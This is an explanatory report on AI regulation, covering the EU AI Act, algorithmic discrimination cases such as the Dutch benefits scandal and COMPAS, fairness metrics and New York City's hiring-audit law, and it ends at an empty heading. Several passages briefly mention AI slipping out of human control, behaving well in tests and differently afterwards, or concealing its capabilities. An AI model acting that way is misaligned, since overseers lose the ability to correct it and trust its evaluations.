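# Governing AI through rules on bias, transparency and accountability: what the laws cover and whether they can reach catastrophic harm

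## The concerns, the laws and the words used

AI regulation is the body of statutes, agency rules and court decisions that governs how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it grew out of a worry that employers, banks, universities and welfare offices had begun using software to make decisions about people, who could neither see how the software worked nor easily challenge the result. Legislators responded with rules against bias, rules on transparency, and rules that make some organisation answerable when a system does harm. The best-known statute of this kind is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A newer worry is that the most capable AI models could contribute to disasters on the scale of a pandemic or worse. Governments now have to decide whether their existing rules can address that risk or whether they need different ones.

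### Bias, opacity and accountability

A retailer with 50 vacancies and 2,000 applicants might buy a program that scores and ranks the applications. Recruiters would read the top 200, and nobody would look at the rest.

Suppose the program's maker trained it on the records of people whom shops had hired as managers over twenty years, most of them men. The program will then score highly whatever those men had in common, including unbroken employment, so women who took time off to raise children will rank lower even though nobody wrote a rule about women. In statistics, a bias is any systematic error, but regulators are concerned with errors that hurt people in particular ways. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, covers biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already forbids. The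 retailer's program falls under the last of these and is a case of algorithmic discrimination, which means unjustified worse treatment or outcomes that an automated system produces for a legally protected group. In the 2024 text of the Act, published by the Council of the EU, legislators justified strict rules on recruitment software partly by saying that it may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" against women, some age groups, disabled people and people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations.

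How to recognise such a bias is less settled than the wording suggests. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) observes that the Act's strictest rules might refer to traditional non-discrimination law or to the fairness measures of machine-learning researchers. A judge will ask whether the retailer can justify the worse outcome for women, while a fairness measure compares numbers between groups, so it can flag a practice that a judge would allow.

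Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given result. The woman in 1,400th place does not know why she is there, the recruiter probably doesn't either, and with many machine-learning systems even the maker cannot fully explain it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview from the EU's executive body, gives the example that if nobody can find out why a hiring system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether someone lost out unfairly. Opacity therefore makes bias harder to detect, which helps explain why the same statutes usually deal with both.

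The remedy is transparency, which in the Council of the EU text covers traceable and explainable systems, notice to people that they are dealing with an AI, and information for the organisations that use the system and the people it affects. For the permitted systems under the strictest rules, *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for instructions that describe a system's capabilities and limitations before it goes on sale, and these go to the retailer rather than the applicant.

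Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for what the system does. Without rules, the retailer can blame the maker for a faulty program, and the maker can blame the retailer for trusting a ranking that nobody checked. Accountability is the vaguest of the three words. The Act's legislators took seven ethical principles from an expert group's 2019 guidelines, and the Council of the EU text explains all of them except accountability. In practice, its meaning comes from specific duties to keep records, admit inspectors, correct faults and pay for damage.

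### How catastrophic harm differs

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Each statute that uses the idea sets its own threshold. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, was a catastrophe but not an existential disaster, because humanity recovered from it.

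AI could contribute to such events by giving a small group the help it lacks to make a dangerous pathogen. It could also do so if people lost control of an AI system, meaning they could no longer direct it, correct it or shut it down.

The retailer's program might wrong several hundred women, or many more if a thousand employers buy it, but the harm grows one decision at a time and somebody may notice along the way. A pathogen can spread across continents before anyone has traced its origin. The retailer can also reopen its vacancies and pay compensation, and a court can order it to stop using the program. These remedies are imperfect, since they can't restore a lost career, but they are possible because there are still courts and claimants, and after an extinction there would be neither.

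Courts have decided discrimination cases for decades, and employers hold records of who applied and who got the job. Regulators have no comparable records of AI catastrophes, and they could never have any of human extinction. A rejected applicant can also be identified and can bring a claim, but nobody can list in advance the people a future pandemic would kill.

Some legal categories, however, cover both kinds of harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working copy of the amended statute, has a single definition of "serious incident" that covers deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A discriminatory ranking and a collapsed power grid could therefore both qualify.

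The Act's definition of risk is harder to apply to catastrophic harm. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduce defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An auditor can estimate both for the hiring program by running past applications through it. The Act does not prescribe a method for combining them, but suppose they are multiplied. An event that would kill ten million people then has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year if its yearly chance is one in 10,000, and one death a year if its chance is one in ten million. Respectable experts could defend either probability for an event that has never happened.

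*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), a student paper that draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. Fry is mostly concerned that official risk calculations reproduce existing inequalities. But the lack of probabilities is a bigger problem for catastrophes than for hiring, where there are records to count.

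### Who is regulated, what is regulated, and when

AI statutes mostly place duties on two kinds of organisation, developers and deployers. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds an AI system or model and supplies it. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, the program's maker is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, an organisation is also a provider if it has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name, so a retailer that commissioned its own ranking program would have the developer's duties. The Act also applies to a company outside the EU, such as one in California, if it sells its system in the EU or its system produces output for use there.

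The rules can apply to a use, a system or a model. Ranking job applicants is a use, and the program that the retailer bought is a system. The program may contain a large language model from another company, which can also summarise contracts, write code and answer questions about chemistry. This is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into many different products. A rule about hiring applies to the program because the retailer uses it to rank applicants, but the rule does not by itself apply to the model's developer.

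Lawmakers also choose when a rule applies. Ex ante rules apply before a product can cause harm, so a developer may have to test it, document it or obtain approval before selling it. Ex post rules apply after harm has occurred, through damages, fines and orders to withdraw a product. Ordinary discrimination law works largely ex post, since a job applicant sues after being rejected.

An ex ante rule can allow developers to sell a system without a public official's approval. Before a developer sells a high-risk system in the EU, the Act requires a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Under the 2024 text from the Council of the EU, developers of most such systems outside regulated products carry out the assessment themselves, with an exception for biometric systems. Legislators justified this partly on the ground that professional certifiers had limited experience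 with risks of this kind. According to Fry, the developer must complete the assessment, register the system in an EU database and sign a declaration before sales begin. Authorities then monitor the market, and the developer must repeat the assessment if the system changes substantially.

### The structure of the EU AI Act

The Act is "risk-based", sorting AI systems into tiers by risk. According to Fry, this style of regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought industry was over-regulated and wanted officials to spend their limited time on the worst dangers.

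The top tier consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission counts nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The next tier is high-risk AI systems, which developers may sell if they meet the Act's strictest duties. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Robot-assisted surgery is an example. A developer whose system has a listed use may still conclude that it poses no significant risk and leave the tier, but must document that judgement and register the system.

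The transparency tier covers systems that could deceive people, such as chatbots and image generators. Most other systems face almost no duties under the Act.

The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which the Council and the European Parliament added to the Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The chapter has an upper layer for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. This layer is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the chapter, while national authorities supervise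 most systems.

The duties begin on different dates. These come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, original eight | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibition on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models: duties | 2 August 2025 |
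| General-purpose models: enforcement | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency rules | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking the output of some older systems) |
| High-risk: listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Act does not cover research and development before a system or model goes on sale or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

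### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

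One reason for the delay was that the technical standards did not exist. The law requires developers to deal with bias but does not specify how much testing is enough. A harmonised standard is a technical document from the European standards bodies that answers such questions, and authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. By then the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption. The European Union also blamed slow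 progress in the member states, several of which were late in setting up enforcement authorities.

The new dates also exempt some older products. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old conditions as long as its design stays essentially unchanged. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private retailer could therefore buy an unaltered 2027 ranking program in 2029, and the Act's high-risk duties would not apply, though ordinary discrimination law would.

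The Act's duties are taking effect in an odd order, given where the law came from. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against the company whose language model is used in the hiring program. The main duties on the hiring program itself are still a year away, even though it is the older and better documented concern.

### Four views on what to do next

Advocates of a harms-first approach want regulators to begin with harms they can already document, such as discriminatory hiring and lending, and to build their powers from there. Others would extend existing disclosure and audit tools to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, so that outsiders can see which dangers developers have found and what they are doing about them. Those most worried about extinction want governments to require approval before developers build or release the most dangerous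 systems, and to set limits that no developer may cross. Sceptics of AI-specific legislation would leave most harms to general law on discrimination, fraud and defective products.

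## The case for regulating documented harms first

Many of the people who want regulators to start with documented harms began by testing systems that companies and governments were already using. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-wrote the best-known audit of commercial face analysis, and Deborah Raji, who studies auditing, helped repeat it a year later. Emily Bender, a linguist, wrote a widely read 2021 critique of large language models with Gebru and others. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, studies the power of technology companies. They differ on details but agree that regulators should deal first with harms that somebody has measured, and should hold the company or agency behind the system responsible.

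Their disagreement with people who worry about extinction became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing. Gebru and Bender were among them. Much of their confidence rests on a few investigations.

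### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for the poorest, and recovers any excess later. In 2013 the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's builders drew up several dozen risk factors by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Each factor that applied to a family added points to its score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. An official reviewed the highest-scoring ones without any explanation of the score, and the families' payments stopped during the review.

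The worst of the damage came from the rules officials then applied. A missing signature was enough for the authority to reclaim everything a family had received, which easily reached tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments. It also had to recover enough money to pay for its detection methods. Families went bankrupt and lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected households, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

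Eva González Pérez, a legal aid lawyer, began working on the case in 2014. Utrecht University's *Searching for the truth together* credits her, two journalists, two members of parliament and several whistleblowers with exposing it. No inspector of algorithms uncovered any of it. The press broke the story in 2018, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The number of victims is still in dispute. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, counts 69,577 parents who applied and 43,753 whom the state had recognised as victims by the end of 2025. Their awards averaged about €40,400. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper's finding that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. Officials had assumed that these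 parents never received a letter warning that their benefits would stop, although the authority's records showed otherwise. The ministry replied that it could not give a number without reassessing every file. Even if the newspaper is right, more than 20,000 families may have a good claim. Nobody has worked out how many of them the model selected. The wrongful demands began years before the authority adopted the model, which Amnesty calls a small but important part of the scandal.

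The evidence of discrimination is firmer. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. The odds of selection by the model (the number selected divided by the number not selected) were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. These comparisons don't separate the effect of descent from that of other factors, such as income. The Institute still found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so the tax authority had to prove in each case that it had not discriminated.

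The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for discriminatory practices in 2021. The next year it fined the office another €3.7 million over a blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Compensation awards in the benefits scandal come to roughly €1.8 billion, more than 250 times the two fines together. The scandal did not end the problem. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes another discriminatory algorithm at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. In November 2024 the government agreed to refund more than 10,000 students, according to NL Times' *benefits scandal* page.

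### COMPAS, a hospital algorithm and Gender Shades

COMPAS is commercial software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, defendants answered a questionnaire on arrival at the jail, the software rated them from 1 to 10, and the county used the ratings mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, reports that the software had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as medium or high risk (805 of 1,795), compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend (349 of 1,488).

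Those 1,154 people were given the wrong label, but that does not by itself mean they spent longer in jail. Statisticians have also argued ever since about whether this comparison is the right test of fairness. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues studied how judges used the scores, drawing on more than 10,000 court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. They estimate that the scores reduced confinement for both Black and white defendants, because judges confined far fewer of the many people rated low risk. The gap between the two groups still widened, so scrapping the scores might have narrowed it but led judges to confine more Black defendants.

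Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores than their illnesses warranted. The researchers could see this because they had both the scores and the medical records from one hospital. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the program's developer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

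In a laboratory test, Gender Shades (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries through three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The study measured errors rather than injuries to people, but police forces were buying face recognition from the same industry. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, public embarrassment had led all three companies to greatly reduce their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, still had an error rate of about 31% for them.

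These results all concern systems from the 2010s, so we can infer little from them about the accuracy of products on sale in 2026. Advocates of the documented-harms view use them as evidence of how companies and agencies behave when nobody checks their systems.

### From the cases to a policy

One argument for regulating documented harms first is that a legislature can find out whether its rule worked. An auditor can count a face-analysis program's errors before and after a company changes it, but nobody can make the same comparison for a law meant to prevent human extinction.

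Measured harms also have identifiable victims, who can tell officials what the statistics miss. González Pérez learned of the Dutch benefits scandal from her clients. Identifying victims is difficult, as the dispute over 20,000 parents in that case shows, but the dispute could at least draw on state files.

Courts already know how to handle such cases. The Dutch Institute used an EU court case to explain its statistics. That case concerned Spanish domestic workers, nearly all of them women, whom the law excluded from unemployment benefit. A regulator can apply the court's reasoning to a risk score without a theory of artificial intelligence. A legislature can therefore act now, without settling what AI will be able to do in ten years.

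The final argument, aimed at people who care mainly about catastrophe, is that the same failures can cause both documented harms and larger disasters. The Dutch tax authority did not assess the model's effect on people's rights before using it, and its officials could not see why the model had flagged a family. Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble, but the government took years to respond. An organisation with these habits would be just as dangerous in charge of a power grid or a model that can help to design viruses. Raji has similarly argued that regulators too readily assume AI products work as advertised, when many fail at their basic task. On this view, a government that forces companies to test their products and answer for the results also protects itself against larger accidents.

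This argument is convincing for disasters caused by carelessness, but less so for dangers that a careful company could also miss, such as a model that behaves well in every test and differently afterwards. How much that gap matters depends on how likely one thinks such a model is. Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement about this risk as one of the root differences between the two groups, since people in AI ethics generally put the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future at close to zero. The groups also differ in values. Ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already worst off, while those focused on catastrophe want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could still fear a pandemic, because pandemics usually hit the poor hardest.

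### The dispute over the word "safety"

A woman arrested because of a false face match has reason to consider the software unsafe. Yet in much of the AI industry, "safety" has come to mean preventing weapons misuse and loss of control, while discrimination falls under "ethics" or "fairness". Critics object that the label determines what gets attention. Bristow and colleagues summarise the complaint as being that reserving the word for extinction risk implies that biased policing does not threaten the safety of the people it affects.

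Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure the shift. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers, meaning research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. In 2025 they overtook ethics papers, of which there were 1,213. The two literatures also rely on different evidence:

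| Share of papers, 2020–2025 | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The first row is less damning than it looks because the study's coding rules did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore be among the 89% counted as mentioning no such harm. Most work on bias in language models was also classified as ethics under the study's definitions, and Silva and Oduro concede that the split partly results from how the categories were defined.

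Other counts don't depend on that choice. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of the safety papers, 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, which is awkward for both sides. Much research of that kind appears in company reports and preprints, which the study left out. Still, "safety" research at the main conferences mostly involves studying the insides of models, attacking them to find weaknesses and training them to behave. Work on catastrophic risk has hardly crowded out other research there.

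The narrow meaning has more practical effect inside companies. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not activate any of the safeguards. The chip maker NVIDIA is an exception. Its framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and sends such cases to an ethics committee, so the other developers evidently chose to leave discrimination out.

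Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres take the criticism further, tracing much of the AI safety movement's thinking back to eugenics. Silva and Oduro build on that account to argue that the field protects a narrow idea of humanity. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that this criticism conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The reply seems right as far as policy goes, because a regulator cannot judge how likely an engineered pandemic is from the history of the people who worry about one.

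### Harm without precedent

The main objection to putting documented harms first is that regulators can't act until people have been hurt. ProPublica had to wait two years to learn who had reoffended. In the Netherlands, five years passed between the model's introduction and the first press reports, and officials were still finishing their review of parents' claims at the end of 2025. That delay was shameful, but the families could still receive an apology. An engineered pandemic might already be impossible to contain by the time the first case was documented. People worried about loss of control add, in Bristow and colleagues' summary, that AI capabilities are growing unpredictably and that nobody knows how to ensure that a system's goals are compatible with human ones.

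Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) argue in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that ethicists should deal with proven injuries to people before they debate rights for robots. Their reasoning works well for robot rights because that debate can wait, but it does not apply to a danger that would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to address it later.

Defenders can answer that their approach includes rules to prevent harm, justified by past cases. After the Dutch scandal, Amnesty International called for mandatory human rights assessments from the design stage onward, and for governments to stop using opaque systems in high-risk settings such as benefit fraud detection. Such rules work best, though, when the next harm resembles the last. An assessor now knows to ask whether a benefits model uses citizenship, but there has been no past loss of control to show assessors what to ask about that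 risk.

Their stronger reply is that states don't yet have the institutions to regulate dangerous models. A regulator would need access to company data, staff who can interpret it and the authority to stop a product. The Dutch Institute waited about five months for each of its first two sets of data, even though the tax authority was cooperating. A state that takes this long to get figures from its own benefits office is not ready to inspect a frontier developer with trade secrets and a large legal department. Inspecting hiring and lending systems would give regulators years of practice on cases where mistakes can still be corrected.

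That is a good reason to build such institutions quickly, but a weaker one for delaying work on catastrophic risk. Inspectors who spend five years on hiring software will learn how to demand records and recognise an evasive answer, but not virology or how to tell whether a model is concealing what it can do. Even a government that fully accepted the case for regulating documented harms first would still have to recruit specialists in those areas in the meantime.

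## How rules against algorithmic discrimination work

American courts and legislators developed most discrimination law decades before anyone sold software to rank job applicants. The newer AI rules make little sense without that older law, because they add tests, notices and paperwork to it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A retailer would be doing this if it told its program for ranking job applicants to deduct points from women. Few employers leave a record of such instructions, and a program that has learned from past records can disadvantage women without them.

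Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The US Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. This shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the diploma or the tests had anything to do with the work.

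A claimant today starts by identifying a practice that causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer shows this, the claimant can win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The retailer would have to show that unbroken employment predicts good work in its shops, and a rejected woman could propose a ranking that ignored career breaks. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, which the Dutch human rights institute presumed had occurred in the benefits scandal. The US government now opposes such claims, but the statute remains in force and applicants can still sue.

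### The four-fifths rule

Almost every selection method produces some difference between groups, so investigators need a way to decide which differences deserve a closer look. Under a rule of thumb they adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

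Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to the retailer, and its program advances 80 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.70, which is below 0.80. If the program had advanced 48 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. An employer that advances four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 1.00. A statistician would therefore also calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a gap if the program favoured neither sex. For the retailer's 350 applicants, that is about one time in fifty. When there are many applicants, the rule can miss a real disparity. A platform that advances 50,000 of 100,000 men and 41,000 of 100,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, although chance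 cannot explain a difference of 9,000 people.

The ratio can also hide a disadvantage to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a program advances 35 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 25 Black women. The ratio is 0.87 both for women against men and for Black applicants against white applicants, but it is 0.63 for Black women against either white women or Black men.

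The federal rule of thumb covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. Disability would be hard to add because disabilities vary widely and many applicants do not disclose them. A program may wrongly score both a deaf applicant and one with a spinal injury, even if they have nothing else in common.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether a practice is relevant to the job. A fire service's strength test may fail the four-fifths rule and still be lawful because the job requires strength. A program that chose applicants by lottery would usually pass, even though a lottery doesn't assess their ability to do the job. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the federal employment agency calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

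### Why no single measure settles fairness

Selection rates say nothing about who was suitable. When a program makes predictions that later prove right or wrong, researchers can compare its errors instead, but there is more than one way to do so. For a program such as COMPAS, which rates defendants' risk of reoffending, four numbers matter in each group:

- The base rate (*p*) is the share of the group who reoffend.
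- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people flagged as risky who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these numbers constrain one another:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

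The formula comes from counting people. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose the program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 350 of them, and because 70% of its flags are correct, it also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 210 of them, along with 90 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, or about 13%. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group,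 even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

Better programming can shrink this gap but cannot remove it unless the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. The counts that ProPublica published for Broward County have the same pattern:

| COMPAS, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| PPV of a medium or high rating | 63% | 59% |
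| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on the two kinds of error. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a medium or high rating was about equally reliable for both groups, and the PPV figures support this. According to the formula, if the software had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap in false positives therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

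The software could still be biased. The base rates come from criminal records, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If they charge Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are biased, and so is every measure that depends on them.

The county could have brought the false positive rates together by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but the same score would then have had different consequences depending on race, which looks like disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress banned employers from using separate cut-off scores by race or sex. A legislature that wants fair software therefore has to decide which error matters more. Wrongly flagging someone may be worse when the result is jail, while missing someone is worse when a hospital is choosing patients for extra care.

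### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City avoided that decision by making employers publish impact ratios without requiring any particular result. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and after two postponements it took effect in July 2023, as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and the research on the law describe these steps:

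1. The employer decides whether its software counts as an "automated employment decision tool". Under the city's rules it counts only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.
2. An independent auditor examines the tool every year. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two, and the auditor may leave out any that make up less than 2% of the data.
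3. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.
4. The employer tells candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for another procedure, but the employer has to provide one only where some other law requires it, for example because of a disability.

An employer that has done all this may keep using the tool whatever the ratios are. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit or notice, but this law sets no penalty for a low ratio, such as 0.40. It also places no duties on the software's developer, because the city has power over local employers but not over software companies elsewhere.

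### What researchers found

Applicants can rarely find the audit reports and notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for them as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students checked 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

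The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some used no such software, and others may have sent notices by email or decided that their software did not count. An employer may owe an audit for a program while another using the same program does not, because it gives interviews more weight. When an employer has no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it owed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer whose clients set their audits aside after the city narrowed the definition of covered software in April 2023, because they thought humans were sufficiently involved.

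Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits, published by 31 organisations in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of those ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to place the audit in the 53%. The later sample was also much larger. Both figures come from employers that chose to publish their audits, so neither describes hiring software in general.

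The published ratios are also less reliable than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the results. Suppose another 50 people had applied to the retailer without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall from 28% to 21%, and the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.53. If the program advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.15. Applying the same method to the real audits, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the share of ratios below 0.80 fell to 28%.

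The rules themselves cause other problems. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so the audit on a company's website may contain little or none of that company's data. If there are too few real applications, the auditor may use test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced the scores with a random number generator.

When a tool scores applicants, an audit that compares the shares of men and women scoring above the median can miss a disparity among the top scorers. The retailer's recruiters read only the top 200 of 2,000 applications. Suppose half the applicants are women, and 500 men and 500 women score above the median. The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, even if the top 200 consisted of 150 men and 50 women.

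### The state audit of the city's enforcement

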